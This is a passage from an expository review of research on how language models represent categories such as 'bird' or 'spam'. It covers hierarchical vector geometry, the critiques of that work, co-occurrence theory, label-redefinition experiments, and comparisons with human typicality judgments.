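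We can use a vector fitted to some mammals to find other mammals, but a vector fitted to part of a shuffled category doesn't help us find the rest, because the shuffled categories are in effect arbitrary lists, such as "dog", "sandwich" and "running". So Gemma's numbers for mammals have something in common that sets them apart from its numbers for other words.

Park and colleagues also calculated that a push along a contrast should change the margins between pairs of words for that contrast, but not the margins for a contrast further down the same branch.

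| Push | Average change in that contrast | Contrast further down | Average change there |
|---|---|---|---|
| plant to animal | 5.13 | mammal to reptile | −0.06 |
| fluid to solid | 9.83 | crystal to food | 0.38 |
| scientist to contestant | 14.42 | athlete to player | −0.15 |

The small numbers on the right are averages over many word pairs. The standard deviations around them range from 1.1 to 1.5, so individual pairs often moved a fair amount in one direction or the other.

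Results for a larger model, LLaMA-3-8B, were much the same. But all of these results concern the unembedding table. The effect of each push doesn't depend on the text, so Park and colleagues could calculate it from the table without running any text through the model. Their results show that the words a model can output fall into categories, but not that its hidden state moves in the "bird" direction when it processes text about a penguin. They show even less about what happens when it processes a spam message.

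### Whether any categories would give the same result

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, object that the right angles and polytopes appear whether or not the categories mean anything. They made up five nonsense categories, each of around a hundred unrelated objects, and the same procedure produced plots that looked like the ones for animals. They also got right angles and polytopes after replacing Gemma's unembedding table with random numbers.

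Part of the explanation is that in a space with many dimensions, almost any two directions are nearly at right angles. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. For random directions in *n* dimensions, the cosine averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1/√*n*. Gemma-2B has 2,048 dimensions, so the standard deviation is about 0.02, and a typical pair is within a degree or two of a right angle. Whitening pushes the tokens' lists even further apart.

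A small case in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* shows how a meaningless hierarchy can pass the test. Imagine a vocabulary of only six tokens, *a* to *f*, in six dimensions, with all their lists at right angles. Call *a*, *b* and *c* "bleggs", and call *a* a "lant", which is a kind of blegg. If each token's list has a single 1 in its own place, the blegg vector is the average of three lists, (⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 0, 0, 0), and the lant vector is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). Their inner product is ⅓, and so is the squared length of the blegg vector. The blegg vector is therefore at right angles to the lant vector minus the blegg vector, just as "animal" should be to "mammal" minus "animal". (The original adds the three lists instead of averaging them, and the relation then fails. Averaging follows from Park and colleagues' own rule for lengths.)

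Park replied to an earlier version of the objection on the online forum LessWrong. He agreed that the original experiments lacked baselines and described several that he and his colleagues had since added.

In one control, they replaced each category's parent with a random category. The cosine between the false parent and the child minus the false parent was far from 0, and they took this to show that high dimensions alone don't explain the right angles. But this control is weaker than it looks, because we would expect the same result if unrelated categories were nearly at right angles. When two vectors are at right angles and equally long, subtracting one from the other gives a vector whose cosine with the subtracted one is about −0.71. The control shows that the relation doesn't hold between just any two categories, but it doesn't address the example of the lants, because lants really are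 a subset of bleggs.

At first the shuffled categories also gave right angles, because each parent's words still included all of its child's words. Park and colleagues then fitted each category to a separate random 70% of its words, so that a parent's sample no longer contained everything in the child's sample. The shuffled categories lost their right angles, with cosines of around −0.2, while the cosines for the real categories stayed close to 0. This answers the objection as far as the right angles are concerned.

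The critics had also found that joy and sadness were at right angles, when opposites should point in opposite directions. Park replied in the discussion under *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, the earlier version of the objection, that the plot had left out the vector for joy. He calculated it and found a cosine of 0.68 between sadness and sadness minus joy, far from the 0 of a right angle. The cosine between sadness and joy themselves was 0.22, so they didn't point in opposite directions either.

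None of the controls makes the polytopes evidence that the model represents categories. Any four points that don't lie in one plane are the corners of a tetrahedron, whether they stand for kinds of animal or for random lists of words. Park replied that the polytopes follow from defining categories as vectors with lengths. That makes them a way of describing a set of alternatives, whether or not the model represents those alternatives.

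The result on held-back words matters more than either shape to the question of whether models represent categories. High dimensions can't produce this result. A vector fitted to the bleggs *a* and *b* has an inner product of 0 with the third blegg, *c*, so it fails to classify *c* as a blegg. Gemma's vectors do classify new members correctly. The information needed for this must have come from something in the training text, and *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) traces the geometry to how often words appear near one another.

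### Categories in the middle layers

The unembedding table is only the last step, and it holds single tokens, so it has no entry for "Babe Ruth". In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) looked for categories in the earlier layers. Their examples were places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics, many with names several tokens long.

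The researchers gave a model a text such as "Osaka is part of" and took its hidden state at the last token of "Osaka". From many such examples, they estimated a linear map (one that only multiplies and adds) from the hidden states of places to the hidden states of the larger places that contain them. They ran the map backwards to get a vector for each parent category, such as "part of Japan", and assigned each new item to the parent whose vector had the largest inner product with the item's hidden state. To make the test fair, they trained and tested on different branches of the hierarchy. For places, they trained on Europe, the Americas and Oceania, and tested on Asia and Africa.

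In Llama 3.1 8B, this method picked the right parent for 52% of research topics, 68% of places, 72% of organisms, 89% of people and 93% of organisations. A simpler method, which averaged the hidden states of each parent's members, was right between 29% and 47% of the time.

Sakata and colleagues also tested whether the models use these vectors. For the prompt "Paris is part of", they subtracted the "part of France" vector from the hidden state for "Paris" in every layer and added the "part of Germany" vector. They counted the edit as a success if the model then gave "Germany" a higher probability than "France". After a similar edit, Llama 3.1 8B's next word identified the baseball player Hank Aaron as a soccer player. But the model still identified LeBron James as a basketball player after an edit meant to change his sport to tennis.

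The table gives results for two of the five subjects, on items that all four models shared. "Read" is how often the vectors picked the right parent, and "changed" is how often an edit succeeded.

| Model | Organisms, read | Organisms, changed | People, read | People, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 90% | 65% | 92% | 69% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75% | 53% | 88% | 64% |
| Qwen3 8B | 81% | 35% | 92% | 46% |
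| Qwen3 14B | 80% | 12% | 85% | 25% |

Harding's first requirement concerns whether a category can be read from a model's hidden states, and the second concerns whether editing those states changes the model's answer. In Qwen3 14B, the hidden states contain plenty of information about what kind of organism something is, but editing them along these vectors seldom changes the answer. Sakata and colleagues suggest that whatever drives this model's predictions may not be linear. If so, the model could still represent the categories in a form that the method can't edit. The two Llama models come much closer to meeting both requirements, although edits for research topics succeeded less than 20% of the time in all four models.

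These percentages don't measure how often a model represents a category, because Sakata and colleagues kept only the items the model had already answered correctly in a multiple-choice quiz. This filtering also makes the errors hard to interpret. In Llama 3.1 8B, the method correctly placed dolphins among the cetaceans but then put them with the fish instead of the mammals. Llama could be misrepresenting dolphins internally, but if it had correctly answered the quiz question about this classification, the method may well be at fault.

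The vectors were also fairly specific to their subject. A map that Sakata and colleagues trained on one subject often picked out the right parents in another, but edits based on it worked much less often, and for some pairs of subjects almost never. *The quasi-semantic competence of LLMs* (2025) similarly found that the direction for "part of a bird" differed from the one for "part of a vehicle". So it seems unlikely that models use one general mechanism to categorize animals, athletes and harassment.

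### What else changes when a category changes

Even when an edit works, it may change more than the researcher intended. Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, studied qualities instead of categories, using 32 scales such as beautiful to ugly and soft to hard. They found a direction for each scale in the middle layers of Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 70B. Then they asked the models to rate 360 words on each scale (for example, whether "piano" was more soft or more hard) while pushing the word's hidden states along a different scale.

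They made the push only at the positions of the word "piano", not at the position where the model chose its answer. The push therefore changed the answer by changing the information available to the later calculation, not by directly forcing the model to say "soft". This is good evidence that the models use these directions.

A push towards "beautiful" also made the model more likely to call a piano soft. In general, the smaller the angle between two scales, the more a push along one changed the answers on the other. These side effects were much weaker in the 70B model, but so were the effects on the intended scale. Park and colleagues' definition requires a push to leave independent contrasts unchanged, and few of these pushes would qualify. Categories that matter to a content filter might affect each other in the same way. If the directions for "rude" and "threatening" lie close together,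 making a model more sensitive to threats could also make it block rude jokes.

Some evidence also casts doubt on whether one fixed vector can stand for a concept. In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) studied 23 models from six families. They recorded how the hidden states for about 1,000 words moved when the surrounding sentence changed, for example from "Thinking of the following concept" to "Thinking of the conceptual category of". Each word moved in its own direction and by its own amount, whereas all the words would have moved together if context had affected them in the same way. No single direction accounted for more than 15% of the variation, and abstract words moved in more varied directions than concrete ones.

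This counts against the simplest version of the linear hypothesis, in which a concept is a single fixed vector. It is less of a problem for sorting, because the representations of a robin and a hammer can move in different directions and still stay on their own sides of the line between birds and other things.

### The same features in different languages

All of these experiments used English, so each model may have states for English words but none for what those words have in common with their translations. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, tested this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small", using the same short sentence in English, French and Chinese.

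To see what happened inside Claude, researchers built a second network that imitates its calculations using "features", units that each tend to respond to something a person can recognise. Some of the features for smallness and for opposites were active in all three languages. Others indicated which language the sentence was in.

Results from an imitation of a model can be misleading, so Anthropic tested Claude itself by changing the corresponding internal states. Replacing "small" with "hot" made Claude answer with the word for "cold" in each of the three languages. Replacing the request for an opposite with a request for a synonym made it give a word that meant something like "small". Anthropic also reported that the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as large in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model.

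These results are hard to explain if the internal states are tied to particular tokens. "Small", "petit" and the Chinese word for small are different tokens, and they usually appear among different tokens. A model that had only learned that "big" tends to follow "the opposite of small is" would have to learn the French and Chinese patterns separately, and there would be no reason to expect the same replacement to work in all three languages. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argued that any beliefs a model has must be about tokens, because tokens are all it learned to predict. But a state that responds to "small" in three languages, and helps produce a different answer word in each, doesn't seem to be about any particular token.

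"Small" is a quality, not a category like "bird" or "spam", so this is only indirect evidence about sorting. It also doesn't show how the shared features arose. Claude's training text includes translations, and words with the same meaning tend to have similar relations to other words in their own language. A model could in principle match "small" with "petit" from those patterns alone.

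## Whether the internal structure is more than word co-occurrence

Park and colleagues fitted vectors to some of Gemma's words for mammals, and those vectors also picked out the other mammal words. If co-occurrence alone can produce this pattern, finding it in a model is weak evidence against Titus's Statistical Hypothesis.

*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, by Andres Nava and Matthieu Wyart, works out mathematically how this could happen. Nava and Wyart start from the observation that words closer together in WordNet's hierarchy tend to appear near each other more often. From that alone, they derive vectors that separate broad categories first and narrow ones later.

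### Measuring co-occurrence

Raw counts are a poor measure of whether two words belong together, because common words appear near everything. Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, compares how often two words appear together with how often they would do so by chance:

$$\mathrm{PMI}_{ij}=\log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j}$$

Here P_ij is the probability that a pair of nearby words consists of the words *i* and *j*, and P_i and P_j are the probabilities of each word on its own. Suppose two words each have a probability of 0.01. By chance, they would make up 0.0001 of all pairs. If they actually make up 0.0003, the ratio is 3 and the PMI is log 3, or about 1.1. A PMI of 0 means the words appear together as often as they would by chance.

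Nava and Wyart use a close relative of PMI, which they arrange in a matrix (a table of numbers) with one row and one column per word:

$$M^{\star}_{ij}=\frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)}$$

For the same two words, this gives 0.0002 divided by 0.0002, which is 1. The value always lies between −2 and 2, and it is almost the same as PMI when a pair is about as common as chance predicts. Earlier work had shown that training word2vec, a 2013 word model that stores one list of numbers for each word, comes close to finding lists whose inner products reproduce this matrix. We can therefore use the matrix to work out roughly where word2vec will put each word.

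The researchers removed every word from English Wikipedia that WordNet does not list as a noun, then counted how often two words appeared within 16 places of each other in the remaining text, giving closer pairs more weight. On average, the matrix value fell by about 71% with each step between two words in the hierarchy. The fitted curve gives 0.57 for words one step apart, 0.17 for two steps and 0.01 for four.

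These are averages over thousands of pairs, and individual pairs can differ a lot from them. "Dog" and "leash" surely appear together more often than "dog" and "whale", although a leash isn't an animal. The theory leaves out such exceptions. It assumes that the value for two words is always positive, depends only on their distance in the hierarchy, and shrinks as that distance grows.

### Why broad categories come first

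A small example shows how this assumption produces categories. Take the words "flower", "tree", "bird" and "fish", in that order, and suppose that the matrix value is 1 for a word with itself, 0.4 for two plants or two animals, and 0.1 for a plant with an animal. (All of these values are invented.)

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.4&0.1&0.1\\0.4&1&0.1&0.1\\0.1&0.1&1&0.4\\0.1&0.1&0.4&1\end{pmatrix}$$

We can now assign 1 to each plant and −1 to each animal. Multiplying the matrix by this pattern gives "flower" a new number, 1 + 0.4 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 1.2. "Tree" also gets 1.2, and the animals get −1.2, so the result is the original pattern multiplied by 1.2. A pattern that a matrix only multiplies by a number is called an eigenvector, and that number, here 1.2, is its eigenvalue.

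The pattern that separates "flower" from "tree" gives them 1 and −1, and gives the animals 0. Its eigenvalue is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. The pattern that separates "bird" from "fish" also has an eigenvalue of 0.6. The remaining pattern has the largest eigenvalue, 1.6, but it gives every word a 1, so it doesn't distinguish between them.

Word2vec's lists have a limited length, so they keep the patterns with the largest eigenvalues. If each list in this example had room for two numbers, "flower" and "tree" would both get (0.63, 0.55), while "bird" and "fish" would both get (0.63, −0.55). The lists would separate plants from animals, but not a flower from a tree. Longer lists would add the finer distinctions. The procedure isn't given the information that flowers and trees are plants. It separates plants from animals first only because 0.4 is larger than 0.1. If every pair of different words had a value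 of 0.4, all three contrasts would have an eigenvalue of 0.6, and the plant–animal contrast would no longer come first.

Nava and Wyart prove two theorems that extend this to larger hierarchies in which every category divides into two, down to the same depth. The first is that the eigenvectors can be chosen so that each one either gives the same number to all words at the same level, or contrasts the two branches below a single category and gives 0 to every other word. The second is that the largest eigenvalue belongs to a pattern with the same sign for every word, and that the main contrast for a larger branch has an eigenvalue at least as large as that for a smaller one. So the contrast between plants and animals comes before the one between birds and fish, which comes before the one between two kinds of bird.

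### The tests on word2vec and Gemma

Real word counts are much messier than this, so Nava and Wyart checked whether the pattern survives in them. They calculated word2vec's lists from the Wikipedia matrix instead of training word2vec itself. They sampled hierarchies of 15 words, with one word at the top, two below it, then four, then eight, and compared the leading patterns in the real lists with the ones the theory predicts. The match was better than when they shuffled the words, even when they only shuffled words within the same small hierarchy. Only 21 words had enough suitable words beneath them for this test. With hierarchies of seven words, 144 did, and most of these also matched the predictions better than the shuffled versions.

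Gemma 2B's unembedding table showed the same kind of structure, and its vectors also separated broad categories first. This is more surprising because Gemma learned to predict the next token from everything before it and never fitted a table of word pairs.

The researchers also built artificial vectors from the fitted curve and repeated Park and colleagues' tests on them. The near-right angles reappeared, and held-back members of a category again scored higher than random words, so neither result requires a special mechanism for hierarchies. But this test is weaker evidence about word counts than the lists from Wikipedia are. The artificial vectors were calculated from distances in WordNet, so they had the hierarchy built in, whereas the real counts could have failed to match WordNet.

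The match was much weaker further inside the models. When the researchers gave Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 1B single words such as "Animal", the hidden states from the middle layer showed the predicted structure only faintly. The researchers did not search for the best layer or prompt, so this result may understate the match. Still, word counts explain the table of output words much better than they explain the states a model computes while reading.

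### Mere statistics, or how a model learns a category

These results may mean that the apparent categories are only a by-product of word statistics. Nava and Wyart lean towards this view, writing that the organisation "may be useful for function, but is not driven by it". Word statistics could also be how a model learns a category. A child who learns what birds are by encountering many of them also learns from statistics, though of a different kind.

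The four-word example gives some support to the second reading. The matrix value for "flower" and "tree" was 0.4, but the inner product of their two-number lists is 0.63² + 0.55², or about 0.7, the same as the inner product of each list with itself. The procedure has discarded the difference between the two plants and kept what distinguishes them from animals, which is close to Rosch's account of what categories are for. So the lists are more than a copy of the word-pair counts, even though they are derived only from those counts.

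But knowing where a pattern comes from isn't enough to establish whether a model uses it. A state learned from word counts can still meet Harding's requirements for representation. Nava and Wyart did not test whether Gemma uses the pattern, but Sakata and colleagues' edits often changed the Llama models' answers. Co-occurrence is therefore little reason to reject the claim that a model represents birds, though it is a good reason not to treat right angles as evidence for that claim.

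The source of a category affects which mistakes we should expect, such as grouping whales with fish. The tests described here can't show how common such mistakes are, because they measured only average agreement with WordNet.

Nava and Wyart also left out much of what makes sorting hard. They kept only nouns with one main meaning, which would probably exclude words like "bat". Their theory fits exactly only when a hierarchy is neat, and WordNet's is not. Most importantly, they studied vectors for single words. A message such as "I know where your daughter goes to school" contains no threatening word, so we could not tell from the vectors of individual nouns whether it is a threat.

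### Categories that exist only in the prompt

The word "bird" appears so often in training data that co-occurrence could always explain how a model uses it. A category that a user has just made up is a harder test. Suppose a charity tells a model that "spam" means any message that asks for money. An invoice from the charity's printing company is now spam, and an unwanted newsletter that asks for nothing is not. The usual associations of "spam" lead to the wrong label for both, so the model has to use the charity's definition to get them right.

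Early studies mostly approached this question by putting a few labelled texts in a model's prompt, changing their labels, and asking the model to label a new text. In 2022, Sewon Min and colleagues found that random labels reduced accuracy only slightly, according to Krishna Kumar's *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025). Accuracy should have fallen further if the models had been learning the task from how the texts were paired with labels. It seems that the examples mainly showed them which task to do, and that the models could already do it.

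Unlike random labels, flipped labels contain a rule that a model could follow. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), Jerry Wei and colleagues reversed the labels on the examples and graded the answers against the original labels. A model that fully adopted the reversed rule would score 0%, while one that ignored it would score as well as usual. Small models did not flip their answers, GPT-3 models fell to chance, and only large models scored clearly below chance. The researchers also replaced the labels with words unrelated to the task. This reduced accuracy more in small models than in large ones, which suggests that the small models relied more on what the label words usually mean.

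This ability depends on training as well as model size. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that instruction tuning, which trains a model to carry out written requests, made models worse at following flipped labels. Training them on examples with arbitrary symbols as labels helped, but their average score was still not significantly above guessing.

Krishna Kumar repeated the flipped-label test on eight open models with between 1 and 12 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Llama 3.1 8B correctly judged whether reviews in one set were positive 90.4% of the time without examples and 92.5% of the time with eight correct ones. Eight flipped examples brought its answers close to chance, with the original label given 47.4% of the time and the flipped one 52.6%. Kumar concludes that examples can't override what labels mean to these models,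 but the "semantic override rate" of exactly zero that he cites would be zero for any model, because it counts an answer only if it matches both the true label and its opposite.

The right answer is also unclear, because the instructions in these prompts still asked for the sentiment of the review, which contradicted the flipped examples. A person might reasonably decide that the examples were mislabelled and ignore them. A written definition is a better test because it states the new rule explicitly.

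### Swapping definitions between labels

Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?*, gave four models definitions attached to the wrong labels. In one task, the models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The three definitions can be attached to the three labels in six ways, only one of which is correct. The researchers graded the answers against the usual labels, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing.

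GPT-4 scored 0.83 with the correct arrangement and averaged 0.74 with the five wrong ones. If it had followed the definitions perfectly, its average for the wrong arrangements would have been about −0.2, given equal numbers of each label. So it mostly kept the labels' usual meanings. In a hate speech task, its score fell further, from 0.42 to 0.27. Mohammadi and colleagues write in one place that models generally put the supplied definitions first, and in another that they often default to what they learned in training. These scores fit the second statement better.

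Definitions still affect how models answer. LLaMA-3 scored 0.36 with correct definitions but only 0.08 with plainly false ones, such as defining "contradiction" as a case where the second sentence must be true if the first is. GPT-4 declined to answer because the definitions conflicted. For a content filter, a refusal may be more useful than a confident label based on the wrong rule.

Political scientists often write a codebook, which defines each category so that different people label texts the same way. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, moved the definitions in three codebooks to different labels. For example, the definition of a rally might appear under "march". They then counted how often a model followed the moved definitions and how often it gave the label human coders had originally chosen. The table shows the results for 200 texts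 from each dataset, with one rearrangement of the definitions.

| Texts | Mistral 7B, followed definition | Mistral 7B, kept original label | Llama 3.3 70B, followed definition | Llama 3.3 70B, kept original label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News reports of US protests | 16.5% | 56.0% | 24.5% | 57.0% |
| Reports of political violence in Pakistan | 6.0% | 15.5% | 24.5% | 45.0% |
| Sentences from party manifestos | 3.0% | 28.5% | 0.0% | 49.5% |

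The remaining answers were other labels or, less often, replies that the researchers couldn't match to any label. A larger test of Mistral, with 1,000 texts per dataset and ten rearrangements, gave similar results. The model followed the definitions 11%, 13% and 3% of the time.

The larger model followed the definitions more often in two of the datasets, but it also kept the original label more often in all three. Both models made many mistakes even with the correct codebook, so some of the other answers must be ordinary errors. A failure to follow a definition therefore doesn't always mean that the model returned to the label's usual meaning.

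Mishra and colleagues gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B extra training on thousands of texts with their original labels. Afterwards, both models kept the original labels more often in every dataset, by between 5 and 29 percentage points. They became reliably better at following the moved definitions in only one of the six cases, and by only 2 points. We would expect this from the training data, but the models' accuracy with the normal codebook also went up, so somebody who checked only that accuracy might have concluded that they had become better at applying the codebook.

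The same problem arises without extra training. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (2026), by Zixian He and colleagues, reports that open models classified political events more accurately when category names came with explanations and coding rules. Because higher accuracy doesn't show that a model is applying the rules, the researchers separately tested the models with swapped definitions.

### When examples carry the new rule

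Models did much better when the prompt included relabelled examples along with the new definitions. In another experiment, Mishra and colleagues swapped two labels in each dataset, such as "assassination" and "terrorism". For each new text, they added similar texts from the training data to the prompt as examples. They scored the answers with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both wrongly assigned labels and missed members of a category. On the reports from Pakistan, Mistral scored 0.37 against the new definitions when the examples kept their old labels, and 0.74 when they had the new ones, almost as high as its usual 0.77.

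So Mistral can use a familiar label in an unfamiliar way, but it may have done so by copying the labels of similar texts instead of applying the definition. To see how much copying alone could achieve, the researchers took a vote among the labels of the retrieved examples, without using a language model. With the ordinary labels, this vote achieved 74% to 93% of the improvement that examples had brought to Mistral on the manifestos and the Pakistani reports.

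According to the exemplar account, people categorize things by a process much like voting among similar examples, so this kind of copying can still be a way of sorting. But here a separate program had chosen which texts counted as similar, so much of the sorting may have happened before Mistral received the prompt.

### Moving the boundary of a category

Giving the definition of "rally" to "march" changes a name but still groups the same events together. The charity's definition of spam changes which messages belong in the category, and Mishra and colleagues point out that their results don't cover this kind of change.

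Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) came closer to testing this in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*. They used several datasets of abusive text, each with its own definition of abuse. One definition, for hate speech, required an attack on somebody's identity, while another, for online games, covered any disruptive behaviour. An insult about another player's aim would fall under only the second. When the researchers gave a model the definition from the wrong dataset, its labels shifted systematically but its reported confidence did not fall. The confidence scores would therefore not alert an operator who had pasted in the wrong policy.

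The models could therefore move a boundary in response to a definition, but they often failed to move it far enough. Across nine models, better prompts corrected only 34.8% of the errors that the models had made when given just the name of the task. These prompts included correct definitions, labelled examples and automatically chosen examples. Errors that a model had made with high confidence were especially hard to correct. (Some of the "errors" may have been mistakes by the human labellers, which no prompt should be expected to fix.)

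Casanova and colleagues also asked each model to explain what makes content toxic, and measured how closely the explanation matched each dataset's definition. Models whose explanations were closer tended to label that dataset more accurately, with a correlation of 0.41 after allowing for differences between datasets. The relationship stayed positive even when the prompt included the correct definition. A model's ability to reproduce the texts themselves was not positively related to its accuracy. This suggests that models bring a general idea of toxicity to the task, and that a user's definition adjusts this idea without replacing it. *LECAT* (2026) also reports that models perform poorly when a prompt contradicts what they have learned about a category.

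### Two ways to work out a task

Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, offer a possible explanation for why a model sometimes adopts a new rule and sometimes falls back on an old one. They trained small models from scratch on artificial data. In one experiment, each training sequence was a series of rolls of one die from a fixed set of biased dice, and the model had to predict the next roll without being told which die it was seeing.

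The model learned a vector for each die in the training set. At the start of a sequence, its hidden state was a mixture of these vectors. With more rolls, the mixture shifted towards the dice that fitted them, as the model identified which training die was being rolled. This method fails for many new dice. A mixture of three training dice can only produce probabilities between those of the three, so it can't match a die that rolls sixes more often than any of them.

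If the training set contained enough different dice, the model also learned to predict rolls of new dice by tracking how often each number had come up. It stored these frequencies in directions nearly at right angles to the vectors for the known dice, so recognising a familiar task and learning a new one used largely separate parts of the hidden state.

If chatbots work in a similar way, a user's definition of spam could fail because the word "spam" triggers the category the model already has. Yan and colleagues found some related structure in existing language models, but learning about a die from its rolls is quite different from reading a definition. To test the idea on definitions, researchers could compare a chatbot's hidden states for messages where it follows the charity's rule with those for messages where it reverts to the ordinary meaning of "spam".

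## How model categories compare with human ones

Models often keep a label's usual meaning even when a user redefines it, so it matters whether they have learned the meaning people use. A model could match people in some ways and not in others. For example, it might put the same animals in the category "bird" as people do, but treat penguins as better examples than robins, or expect a bird with a broken wing to fly.

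### Boundaries

Shani and colleagues made the broadest comparison, using 1,049 items in 34 categories from two of Rosch's studies and McCloskey and Glucksberg's study of borderline cases. They tested more than 40 models, the largest with 72 billion parameters, but could not include closed frontier models such as GPT-5 and Claude.

For each model, the researchers took one list of numbers per item and grouped the lists with k-means. This procedure starts with a chosen number of points, assigns each item to the nearest point, moves each point to the average of its items, and repeats until the groups stop changing. The researchers asked for as many groups as there were human categories, but they did not give k-means the human category labels, so any agreement with people had to come from how the model's numbers were arranged.

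They measured this agreement with adjusted mutual information, or AMI. Mutual information is how much we learn about an item's group in one sorting from its group in the other. Since even random groups overlap a little, AMI subtracts the amount expected by chance:

$$\mathrm{AMI}=\frac{I-E[I]}{\tfrac12(H_P+H_M)-E[I]}$$

Here *I* is the mutual information between the people's groups and the model's, and *E*[*I*] is its average over random groups of the same sizes. H_P and H_M are the amounts of information needed to specify an item's group in each sorting.

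For example, people would sort a wren, an ostrich, a stool and a wardrobe into birds and furniture. It takes one bit to specify which of two equal groups an item is in, so H_P and H_M are both 1. If the model's groups are the same as the people's, *I* is also 1. If the model sorts by size, putting the wren with the stool and the ostrich with the wardrobe, knowing an item's group doesn't help us guess whether it is a bird, so *I* is 0. A random split into two pairs matches the human one a third of the time, so *E*[*I*] is ⅓. The matching groups therefore have an AMI of (1 − ⅓)/(1 − ⅓) = 1, and the groups based on size have an AMI of (0 − ⅓)/(1 − ⅓) = −0.5, which is below the 0 we would expect from chance.

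Shani and colleagues report an average score of about 0.45 for the tables in which models first look up their tokens, and about 0.55 for hidden states from each model's best layer. BERT-large, with only 340 million parameters, reached 0.60, at least as high as models a hundred times its size. Word2vec and GloVe, older models that store one list of numbers per word, did about as well as many modern models, as we would expect if co-occurrence is enough to produce broad categories.

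We should be cautious about the lower average. In the paper's breakdown of scores for the lookup tables, BERT-large scores between 0.16 and 0.27, depending on the dataset, while Llama 3.1 70B scores less than 0.04 on all three. The higher average is also somewhat inflated, because the researchers picked each model's best layer by its AMI.

If we accept the figure of 0.55, the models' groups resemble the human ones much more than random groups would, but are far from identical. The figure does not mean that the models put 55% of items in the right category. Some of the mismatch may not be a mistake, because k-means puts every item in exactly one group, whereas a knife can be both a tool and a weapon. K-means may also have sorted items by a different but sensible standard, such as size.

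Shani and colleagues also argue that models compress their categories more aggressively than people do, but their evidence for this is weak. Their score adds two quantities, the information that an item's group gives about which item it is and the average squared distance between items and the centre of their group. A lower score means more efficient categories, and the models' clusters scored lower than the human categories. However, those clusters came from k-means, which works by reducing the same squared distances. People's categories have no vectors, so the researchers presumably used the models' vectors to measure their spread too. If so, clusters fitted to those vectors would have an advantage over any categories that came from elsewhere.

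### Typicality

Shani and colleagues next tested whether models rank the members of a category as people do. They measured the cosine similarity between each item's vector and its category's, such as "robin" and "bird", and compared it with people's typicality ratings using Spearman's rank correlation:

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here *d* is the difference between an item's two ranks and *n* is the number of items. A correlation of 1 means that the two orders are the same, 0 means that they are unrelated, and −1 means that one is the reverse of the other. (This version of the formula assumes that there are no ties.)

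Most models had correlations below 0.2. On Rosch's larger set of ratings, the correlation was 0.16 for the lookup table of Llama 3.1 70B, 0.28 for BERT-large and 0.35 for word2vec. Shani and colleagues conclude that models capture category boundaries but miss much of the internal structure of categories.

However, the closeness of two word vectors is a doubtful measure of typicality. "Robin" is also a first name, which may pull its vector away from "bird" without making robins less typical birds. Writers may also call an ostrich "the largest bird" more often than they mention that a robin is a bird. The paper also describes its measure inconsistently. The main text describes similarity to the category's name, but the results captions describe similarity to the centre of a cluster, which could give a different ranking.

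The researchers also seem to have ranked items from all the categories together, since correlations as small as 0.09 count as statistically significant, and that would take roughly 500 items. Ranking the categories together can hide agreement within each one. Suppose people rank four items from most to least typical as chair, robin, penguin, clock. A model gives "robin" and "penguin" similarities of 0.6 and 0.5 to "bird", and gives "chair" and "clock" similarities of 0.4 and 0.3 to "furniture". The model orders the birds and the furniture as people do. But its combined order is robin, penguin, chair, clock, and the correlation with people's order is only 1 − (6 × 6)/(4 × 15) = 0.4.

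Using the lookup table to judge a whole model has a further problem. The table holds vectors for tokens rather than words, and Llama models split the items in this study into an average of about 2.2 tokens each. The vector for a word like "ostrich" may therefore be an average of the vectors for two fragments, neither of which refers to an ostrich. Shani and colleagues found that the number of tokens did not correlate with their results, so this splitting can't be the main reason some models did worse than others. But the table still leaves out everything a model computes after looking up its tokens.

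To include some of that computation, the researchers put each item in a sentence such as "This is a robin" and took its hidden states from the layer where the clusters best matched human categories. This did not generally raise the correlations, which were weak in the hidden states as well as in the lookup table. BERT-large's fell from 0.28 to 0.15, while Llama 3.1 8B's rose from 0.11 to 0.13.

But this test still gives models little opportunity to represent typicality. A model that processes text from left to right has only "This is a" as context when it reaches "robin", so nothing makes the category relevant. The researchers also chose each layer for how well it separated categories, and another layer may have ranked each category's members better.

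Misra and colleagues used models' predictions to test typicality. In their experiment with openings such as "A robin is a", the probability of the category word correlated with Rosch's ratings at between 0.24 and 0.41. Larger models generally did better. However, a simple program that predicted each word from the previous four came close to some of the smaller models, so memorised phrases could explain a good part of the result.

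They also tested whether models generalise more readily from typical members of a category. People who learn that robins have an unfamiliar property are more willing to believe that all birds have it than people who learn the same thing about penguins. The researchers gave models sentences such as "Robins can dax" and measured the probability of "All birds can dax". Models tend to repeat a property they have just read, whatever category comes next, so the researchers adjusted for how likely each model was to attribute the property to an unrelated category. The correlation with people's typicality ratings was again positive but modest.

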